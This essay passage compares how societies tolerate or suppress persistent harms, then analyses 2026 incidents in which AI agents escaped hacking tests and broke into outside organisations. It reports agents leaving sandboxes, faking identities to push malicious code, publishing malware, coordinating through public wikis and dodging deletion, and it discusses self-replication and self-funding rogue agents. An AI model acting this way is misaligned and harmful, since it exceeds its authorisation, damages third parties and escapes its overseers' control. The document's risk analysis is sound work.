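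It is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a particular death. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors couldn't show that the delay had killed her. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, and delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). One hospital group later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first time health officials had publicly confirmed such a link.

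One reason deaths from ransomware attacks on hospitals haven't caused more outrage is that most are visible only in statistics. About three in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die, compared with four during an attack, according to SecureWorld (2024). Nobody can tell which of the four would have lived without the attack. Researchers estimated that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years, or about 7 to 11 a year. The estimate leaves out younger patients and many others, but even several times that number would be small next to road deaths.

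Hospitals may also fail to record the harm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 132 kinds of patient harm in 59 published studies and another 184 in Reddit posts. Anonymous posts are weak evidence for any particular case, but staff may have few other places to speak. The barriers to reporting listed in the review include pressure on staff to keep quiet, confusion about how to report harm, and the failure of electronic reporting systems during the attack.

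The hospital's own losses are modest and brief. Patient numbers recovered within about three weeks, and McGlave and colleagues estimate that hospitals lost an average of $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of a year's total. Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and their own death rates did not measurably rise. A city can therefore get through an attack without a visible catastrophe.

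### Refusing a harm without ending it

Few people would call deaths from ransomware an acceptable consequence of using computers. But a society can consider any level of a harm unacceptable and still fail to make it rare, so the claim that it rejects a harm and the claim that it has suppressed that harm need separate evidence.

Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example of a harm that societies refuse to accept. A bank can openly admit that it tolerates some card fraud, but no company could say the same about these images. In the United States, possessing them is a crime, and online services must report any they find. The crime is clearly not rare, though. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects the reports, received 20.5 million in 2024, although the number depends on how hard companies look, and many reports concern the same images or users abroad.

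Refusing to tolerate a harm still changes what companies are willing to do. In 2006, banks, card networks and internet companies formed a coalition to cut off payments to websites selling child sexual abuse images, five years before Visa tightened the rules that hurt spam merchants. Offenders also trade these images without money, so payment controls can't eliminate the trade. In the steady-state model, moral refusal can keep the removal rate higher than financial interests alone would justify, but not necessarily above the spread rate.

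Harms can also decline even when hardly anyone regards them as a great moral evil. Car-warranty robocalls nearly disappeared, and many sellers of counterfeit software closed.

Attacks on hospitals are closer to the first example. The American Hospital Association calls them "threat-to-life" crimes, and Britain's planned ban on ransom payments by public bodies would cover its public hospitals. But the gangs' leaders remain in Russia, and hospitals have to plan for the next attack. Their planning looks like acceptance, but it may only reflect a lack of better options.

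### What seven cases can support

The cases suggest that suppression is most likely when offenders depend on something a few organizations control, and those organizations have a lasting reason to use that control. Airport gates met both conditions once the government required screening. Spam merchants depended on a few banks, but nobody kept pressuring the banks on behalf of email users. Dread seems to matter mostly because it makes people willing to pay for control. It probably helped bring about airport screening, but it couldn't have stopped hijackers without a gate where passengers could be screened.

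The decline of kidnapping supports this explanation less well, since the 'Ndrangheta's move into cocaine, a better business, may have reduced kidnappings more than any policy did.

The sample is also too small for a comparison of rows to distinguish between the explanations. All three suppressed crimes endangered hostages and required offenders to be present, while the four persistent crimes normally do neither. A theory based on fear therefore fits the table as well as one based on physical access.

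Even an irrelevant trait could fit by luck. Suppose each of 20 unrelated traits is equally likely to be present or absent in each crime. The chance that a given trait divides the seven crimes exactly as history did, in either direction, is 2/2⁷, or 1 in 64. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (63/64)²⁰ = 27%

Changes within a single crime are better evidence than differences between crimes, because more of the other conditions stay the same. Hijackings collapsed when screening began, though harsher sentences and the agreement with Cuba came at about the same time. Pirates captured no ship with armed guards during the years when attacks fell, even though they still had a haven on shore. Sellers of counterfeit software closed while similar pharmacies that used the same kinds of banks survived. None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, but they all suggest that controlling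 something offenders need reduces the crime.

A lasting collapse in ransomware would count against this explanation if its leaders were still safe in Russia and had plenty of ways to collect money. So would a disaster that killed hundreds of hospital patients but led to no serious new effort, because it would suggest that dread matters less than the history of hijacking implies. Britain is already testing whether it matters who bears the losses, since its banks control the accounts that scammers need and must now refund most victims of transfer scams. If those losses are still rising in several years, making the organizations that control a chokepoint pay for the harm will look much less promising.

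## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: early signs of absorption and refusal

Most of the harms in that comparison were years old before anyone studied how societies had responded to them. The response to a new kind of intrusion that appeared in 2026 can be followed almost from the beginning. In these intrusions, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, entered the computers of organizations that no person had chosen as targets.

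### What the agents did

The first case to become public involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company had meant to keep off the internet reached it anyway, entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers, and obtained some private data.

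OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Meta announced on August 6 that one of its models had hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). By September, Google had confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

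The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that invented identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Outside researchers then found activity that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The Nightingale collective counted roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were using the wiki to trade answers on a test. Nolan (2026) reported traces of agent activity on at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing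 sites*. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

None of these agents was self-sustaining, meaning able to obtain the money and computing it needs to keep running, with no operator who directs it or can stop it. They ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of the first alert, and OpenAI stopped its tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number and didn't find any.

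The agents did influence each other. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, and when engineers unknowingly erased the messages during a repair in early July, the agents had a new message board within days. That is a faster recovery than spam made after the McColo shutdown. But new agents joined only because OpenAI kept starting them, so the company could end the activity by ending the tests, once it noticed. Noticing often took a long time:

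| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | About two months, including June 2026 | September 4, 2026 |
| OpenAI agents in Australian health statistics | June 18, 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16 (the breach) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
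| AISI's tests | July 25–28, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

Four of these five began before OpenAI's first announcement. The many disclosures that autumn therefore came largely from people searching old records, and are poor evidence that intrusions were becoming more common.

Both Anthropic and AISI emphasized that their cases came from hacking tests run with some safeguards off. The Australian case is harder to dismiss because the agents were doing ordinary data gathering. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's agents made four unauthorized attempts to access government and university systems during such work. One reached non-public Medicare statistics, though apparently no patient records. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a similar case on a smaller scale, in which an Australian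 man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class and it canceled a stranger's reservation.

### Signs of absorption

OpenAI calls its agents' unwanted posts "agent spam", according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The name fits because the posts cost OpenAI almost nothing and someone else has to clean them up. If the German wiki's administrator needed ten seconds to remove each of 17,000 posts, the job would take 47 hours. The administrator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, and one agent responded by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the most serious cases first and also examining "lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity", as quoted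 in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. That order is reasonable, but it also leads people to treat spam as a nuisance to be managed.

Treating the intrusions as ordinary security incidents looks like another sign of absorption, but here it also encouraged disclosure. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident, investigated at once and disclosed its role. It classed the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend, and told the public nothing about them until the researchers published. Companies already had procedures for reporting breaches but none for reporting misalignment.

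Both companies later changed their explanations. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because an outside contractor had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. After a fuller review, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Better network settings would address the contractor's mistake, but addressing the recklessness requires a different model, which is much harder to produce.

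AISI advised everyone else to practise "standard cyber hygiene", such as checking outside code carefully and signing up for a free government warning service. The advice is sound, because a careful human reviewer stopped AISI's most serious case. But following it also means more work for possible victims because of risks that AI developers and testers create.

Insurers were preparing for losses from AI before July. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. The *Financial Times* had reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission for their own exclusions. Some insurers at Lloyd's instead backed Armilla, a startup that began selling cover for losses from AI errors in 2025.

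These exclusions mostly concern the liability of a business whose AI harms someone else. An organization that an agent breaks into would more likely claim on its own cyber policy, which typically covers unauthorized access. Suppose such a break-in costs a hospital $2 million and its insurer pays. Other hospitals then share the cost through their premiums, and the developer pays none of it unless the insurer sues. This would be the same kind of absorption as with ransomware. But an AI company that can't insure its own liability has more reason to contain its agents.

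Some people who follow AI closely soon sounded used to the news. By August 5 there had been at least four such disclosures in a month (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The programmer Simon Willison began his post about the German wiki with "Here we go again" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that agent escapes might be "the new normal" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). But he was also describing what worried him most about the incidents, so he may have expected more escapes without accepting them.

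It is too early to look for fading coverage. From July 21 to October 16, a new disclosure came at least every three weeks, so people had no quiet period in which to forget the subject. These dates show how often disclosures appeared, but not how many people read about them.

Polls need similar caution, because Americans were uneasy about AI long before July. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. A late 2026 poll in which majorities worried about AI and favored regulation would therefore be little evidence of the intrusions' effect. Detecting a change would require answers to an identically worded question from before and after July, and even then it would be hard to separate the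 effect of the intrusions from that of other AI news.

### Signs of refusal

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". It delayed some training of its most advanced models, and Axios reported that in August it was "consciously slowing down research", including work on its Astra model. Anthropic publicly supported coordinated limits on the pace of AI development. These are unusual steps for companies in a race. In 1969, for example, no airline offered to cut its flights while it worked on hijacking. The AI companies' steps were voluntary, and the companies can reverse them.

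Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce the behavior. In a simulation Anthropic based on one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has doubts about how well the simulation predicts what models do on real systems, but a 30% rate on those systems would still be alarming.

Governments responded faster than they had to most of the older harms. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a coalition of state attorneys general told the company in a letter that it had failed to confirm its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). The coalition had 15 members (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Australia opened a forensic investigation and criticized OpenAI for taking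 about three months to notify it.

California went furthest. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the public. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by sending him blog posts and redacted messages.

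The argument about who should pay is the clearest case of refusal so far. Bonta's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and objected to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This argument about an externality is close to the opposite of telling everyone to improve their cyber hygiene.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have reported intrusions, but that is also a good reason for a rule that covers all of them.

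The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned what its agents had done. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. Neither version helps OpenAI much, because the company also acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.

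California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If misleading a million customers about safety counted as a million violations, it would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties. The case may take years, as did one in which a group of California cities and counties used the same nuisance theory against makers of lead paint. That case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

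New legal duties have been slower to appear. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* criticized federal rules in August as voluntary and state laws as full of loopholes. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, requires developers to report certain incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and none of the known intrusions seems to have caused either.

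OpenAI filled part of the gap with its own disclosure framework, though it still decides which incidents qualify. It published six incidents under the framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more in October. It rated two of the October incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A Democrat in Congress promised hearings if the party won the House in November (Fortune, 2026). The Democrats won and take control in January 2027.

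### Less than five months of evidence

Hijacking, Somali piracy and Italian kidnapping each went on for years before becoming rare, so at the same stage all three would have looked tolerated. A slow early response to intrusions by AI agents is therefore weak evidence that the public will come to accept them. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously and spam continued, so early determination to stop the intrusions is also weak evidence that the public won't come to accept them.

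Nobody yet knows how common the intrusions are. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. One of those ten runs used an OpenAI model, so the other nine were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among roughly 141,000 records, or about one in 23,500. The two organizations counted different things, and AISI had given its agents internet access and a very hard task. California's figure of 80 losses of control comes with no total to compare it to, so it could reflect either a careless company or one that runs an enormous number of tests.

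The known damage is also small. Hugging Face lost some private data, and website owners had to delete posts. No one has tied a death or a long shutdown to these agents, so the public's tolerance for a serious accident is untested.

For now, a few companies control the computers that run the most capable agents, so they have the kind of control over offenders that airports had over hijackers. California's lawsuit could give them a lasting reason to use it. That advantage may not last long. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download and run, to reach similar abilities soon.

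## Whether self-sustaining AI agents would be absorbed in the same way

The organizations behind the 2026 intrusions could switch their agents off, but a self-sustaining agent would keep running after the person who started it lost control of it or lost interest. Nobody seems to have found one yet. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Saxton (2026) quotes the line in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

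### How close current systems are

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, lists four things an agent must be able to do to replicate itself: obtain money and other resources, get hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy on new computers, and keep it running for a long time. An agent that rents a company's model doesn't need the weights, but the company can cut it off.

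The tests found that five leading models posed no credible threat at the time, although the best one was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and an agent on its own may not get that many. The models struggled most with identity checks and with staying in operation.

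Results from 2026 are more worrying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the best AI system copied a working model to another machine in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for an older system from the same company. Other researchers built a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that ran AI models on the machines it broke into. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) put the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices.

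Criminals already use some features of self-sustaining AI agents. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes a malicious agent, caught by the security company Symantec, that ran on strangers' AI models and had instructions to mine cryptocurrency without asking for approval. It had human operators, so it wasn't self-sustaining, but its victims paid for its computing.

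Skeptics object that the tests were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the largest models currently need too many resources to copy themselves, and thought human attackers were the more immediate worry. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that in Anthropic's test, the target devices required no login and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman themselves called the result an upper bound.

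These are good reasons to doubt that today's agents could survive for long on real networks, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents could do so in 2027, because the relevant abilities are improving quickly. But none of the tests shows an agent supporting itself for months while people try to remove it.

### Why people might get used to them

An early self-sustaining agent would probably fund itself through small frauds, since a large theft would attract investigators. If ten thousand agents each stole $500 a month to pay for computing, they would take $60 million a year, or about 0.3% of the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. That amount would be too small to notice in the national figures, and most of the victims would assume that a person had cheated them.

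Companies can also limit the agents without a new law. Banks can close their accounts, email providers can filter their messages, and cloud companies can suspend their service. An agent that rents a leading model has to send every request through the company that runs the model, which can look for signs that no human is involved. If these measures kept losses small, each company would probably come to treat agents as one more item in its fraud budget.

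Some commentators expect most self-sustaining agents to be welcome. They argue that fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy, so most agents would do better by selling something useful, such as translation or programming. This is plausible for agents that can find customers and open accounts. But an honest agent has to pay for its computing and compete with agents that steal theirs, so honest agents might not stay in the majority.

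Honest agents would also make dishonest ones harder to remove. Suppose 100,000 agents are operating and 5% of them commit fraud. A payment company's detector catches 90% of the fraudulent agents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If the company closed every flagged account, it would shut out 4,500 fraudulent agents and 4,750 honest ones. The honest agents' customers would complain, and the company might loosen its detector, as banks tolerate some card fraud to avoid declining legitimate purchases.

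### Why agents differ from spammers

Spammers needed about four months to recover from the McColo shutdown. AI can make recovery much faster. The security company Trend Micro examined a criminal operation that kept written instructions an AI could use to restore the operation on a new server. The company concluded that takedowns still work but matter much less than before.

An agent could also improve by switching to a better model when someone releases one. Removing agents might even speed up their improvement as a group, because defenders find the most conspicuous ones first, and the survivors and their copies would be harder to find.

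Defenders will have AI too. *Import AI* suggests that people may need to release their own agents to act as "white blood cells". But a defender normally needs permission to enter an infected computer, and may have to ask thousands of owners who don't know anything is wrong. It is hard to say which side would adapt faster.

The threat of prison would also fail to deter an agent, which doesn't weigh the likely punishment as Becker's theory assumes offenders do. The police could arrest the person who released the agent, but that wouldn't stop it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) describes a man who sets an agent on his former girlfriend, regrets it, and can't call it off because copies are running on thousands of computers. It calls the wider result an "agentic tragedy of the commons", in which a small minority of users could spoil the internet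 for everyone.

Police would have one advantage when there is no human offender, because they would not need to extradite or convict anyone. They could wipe the computer an agent runs on if the owner agreed or a court allowed it, but this would help only if they could find most of the agent's copies.

The largest difference is tail risk, the chance of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones. A spam campaign can do serious damage if it spreads malicious software, but the spam itself doesn't become more capable. Agents that nobody controls might eventually disable essential services or become too capable for anyone to remove. No one can reliably estimate how likely that is, but suppose, purely for illustration, that agents cause $1 billion a year in ordinary losses and carry a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds an average of $10 billion a year, ten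 times the ordinary losses. A decade would still have about a 99% chance of passing without one, so a society that judged agents by experience would probably put their cost at $1 billion a year.

### A stable nuisance and a rising one

In the steady-state model, agents end up occupying a share of the vulnerable machines equal to 1 − g/b, where b is the weekly spread rate and g the weekly removal rate. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 AI model servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Suppose agents can run only on those servers and defenders remove 19% of the agents each week:

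| Weekly spread rate | Share of servers occupied | Servers occupied | Removal rate needed to keep the share at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5% | 8,750 | 0.19 |
| 0.22 | 14% | 23,900 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 37% | 64,200 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 53% | 91,900 | 0.38 |

As long as the spread rate stays at 0.20, the agents are a stable nuisance. Defenders clear about 1,660 servers in an average week, and agents take over about as many others. But if better models raise the spread rate by 10%, to 0.22, the number of occupied servers nearly triples. If the spread rate doubles, defenders have to double their removal rate to keep that number from changing.

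A slow start would offer little reassurance, because growth could become much faster if the spread rate rose. At a spread rate of 0.20, ten agents would take about 69 weeks to become twenty, so anyone watching would probably conclude that they weren't going to spread. At 0.40, the same ten would double in a little over three weeks.

Household devices could be much worse. Zhou and Freeman expected an agent spreading across them to double its numbers in a matter of days. Suppose the doubling time is three days when nobody removes any copies. The agent dies out only if the average copy lasts less than

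3 / ln 2 = 4.3 days

If the average copy lasted two weeks, agents would occupy about 69% of the vulnerable devices. For comparison, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for about two months before the public learned of it, even though their posts were publicly visible.

The model probably exaggerates how long a high level would last, because it keeps the removal rate fixed. Companies spend more on defense as their losses grow, as cyber insurers did when ransomware claims rose. A realistic path might be repeated surges, each followed by a partial recovery. Better agents might also spread to machines that earlier ones couldn't use, so the number of agents could grow even if their share of vulnerable machines stayed the same.

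### The conditions for tolerance

Several conditions that helped other online harms persist would also apply to early agents. Their thefts would be small and scattered, so no victim would have much reason to campaign against them. Many of the people harmed wouldn't notice. The owner of a hijacked TV box might lose a little speed and electricity, and would have hardly any reason to clean it for the next victim's sake. The police could also do less than they can against ransomware, where they can at least arrest some of the affiliates.

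It is less clear whether agents would depend on a chokepoint. The most capable models are too large to run outside data centers, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that small models anyone can download are harder to contain because no company controls where they run. Agents that need a rented model could therefore face a chokepoint, while agents that can manage with a small one wouldn't.

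Who would pay for suppression also depends on where the agents run. A few large AI companies could afford to monitor their customers for such agents, and lawsuits like California's might give them a reason to. The makers of cheap TV boxes have thin margins and little to gain from protecting strangers. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Of these conditions, only the severity of the worst plausible event clearly favors refusing to accept self-sustaining agents. Such an event could frighten people enough to pay for controls, as the hijackers' threat to Oak Ridge did for aviation security. But fear works best when there is something to control, and suppression looks possible and fairly inexpensive while agents still depend on large models. Once they don't, societies may have to live with them whether or not people find that acceptable.

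### Whether a warning would be heard

Many people assume that a warning shot, meaning a frightening but limited accident, would lead governments to act in time. In 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, published a framework for judging whether that would happen. Under the framework, the accident has to be likely, early enough for a response to help, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People then have to blame AI and turn against its further development, and a suitable policy has to be ready.

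The MIRI researchers applied this to AI-assisted cyberattacks on essential services. They thought such attacks could easily be visceral, since people notice when they lose power or can't get fuel. But the attacks might worsen so gradually that people adjusted to each step, and few would be surprised after years of warnings. Any backlash might also turn into demand for more AI to defend against the attacks. The researchers concluded that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

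They left fully autonomous rogue agents for future work, but agents that support themselves through small frauds would meet these standards even less well. A $40 theft isn't visceral, a slow rise in fraud isn't sudden, and victims would seldom know that AI was responsible.

The framework usefully lists what can go wrong, but almost any list of eight required conditions would make failure look likely. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. In practice the conditions would often be met together, because a sudden disaster is also likely to be visceral and unexpected.

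Earlier cases give the framework mixed support. The Colonial Pipeline attack was sudden and visceral, yet ransom payments reached a record two years later. By 1972, Americans had been getting used to hijackings for about five years, but screening followed within two months of the Flight 49 hijacking. Gradual harm can therefore delay a response without preventing it, as long as a worse event leaves time to act. Hijackings left time because each one ended and a hijacker couldn't copy himself.

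The writer Gwern Branwen makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens, so people can disagree about whether the event was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Early misbehavior by a weak AI also tends to look incompetent or even funny. His main example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, people made jokes and songs about it, and similar behavior from later models no longer seemed remarkable.

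Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI escape attempts would be absorbed in the same way in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each attempt would be slightly more competent than the last, so it wouldn't seem like news. They allow that a minor disaster might turn the public against AI, and that politicians might even use one to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But they think this would require people in government who were already prepared to act.

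Branwen is right that an event can't settle in advance how people will interpret it, but that doesn't mean they will always choose the reassuring interpretation. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot and delayed some of its training. Branwen's argument explains why a society might ignore near misses, but it doesn't let us predict which ones.

### Alarm about agents that people can see

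A good reply to all three arguments is that a program acting on its own could alarm people in a way that fraud never has. In Slovic's terms, it would be unfamiliar and seem uncontrollable, unlike card fraud. The intrusions of 2026 killed nobody and did little known damage, but they drew public and political attention far faster than spam did. Some people nicknamed July 22 "Skynet Day" after the AI in the *Terminator* films, according to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI*. American lawmakers were pushing for a mandatory AI "kill switch", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told developers they should always be able to "pull the plug".

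Some people who study self-replicating agents hope that clumsy ones appear early, because an agent visibly sustaining itself would be more convincing than any laboratory test. They may be right about the first few. But agents that attract attention are the easiest to remove, so those that last would mostly look like ordinary customers or ordinary software. The public would then probably see fewer agents even if more were running, and could become calmer as the remaining ones became harder to find.

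Alarm also has to lead to measures that work. Requiring developers to build a kill switch into their own systems would have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner, but it would not stop an agent running on a downloaded model in a stranger's TV box, because whoever released the agent could remove the switch first.

### Tolerance and safety

Whether people would tolerate self-sustaining AI agents depends on losses, habits and politics, and the history of online crime is fairly good evidence about this. If the first agents stole small amounts and companies refunded most victims, people would probably put up with them, at least for a few years, though that could change quickly if an agent shut down a hospital.

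Whether it would be safe to tolerate self-sustaining AI agents depends on how capable they could become and whether anyone could still remove them later. The history of spam is almost no help in judging either question. People tolerated spam for decades without a catastrophe, but they would have been just as calm if it had carried a small yearly chance of one. Public alarm isn't evidence of danger either, since people might panic about agents that could never do much harm.

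Tolerance would be reasonably safe if agents stopped improving, or if defenders could reliably remove them faster whenever they had to. Neither seems likely enough to count on. In the example with 175,000 servers, defenders could eliminate the agents early by raising their removal rate from 0.19 to just above 0.20, an increase of about 5%. If they waited until the spread rate had doubled, they would need to more than double the removal rate. Security budgets usually rise in response to damage, but the agents would be doing the least damage at the start, when they were easiest to eliminate.

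A government that chose to wait would at least need to know how fast agents were spreading and how long the average copy lasted. Losses wouldn't show this, because good filters can keep them flat while the number of agents grows. Spam is a discouraging precedent, because most figures on its volume have come from companies that sell filters.
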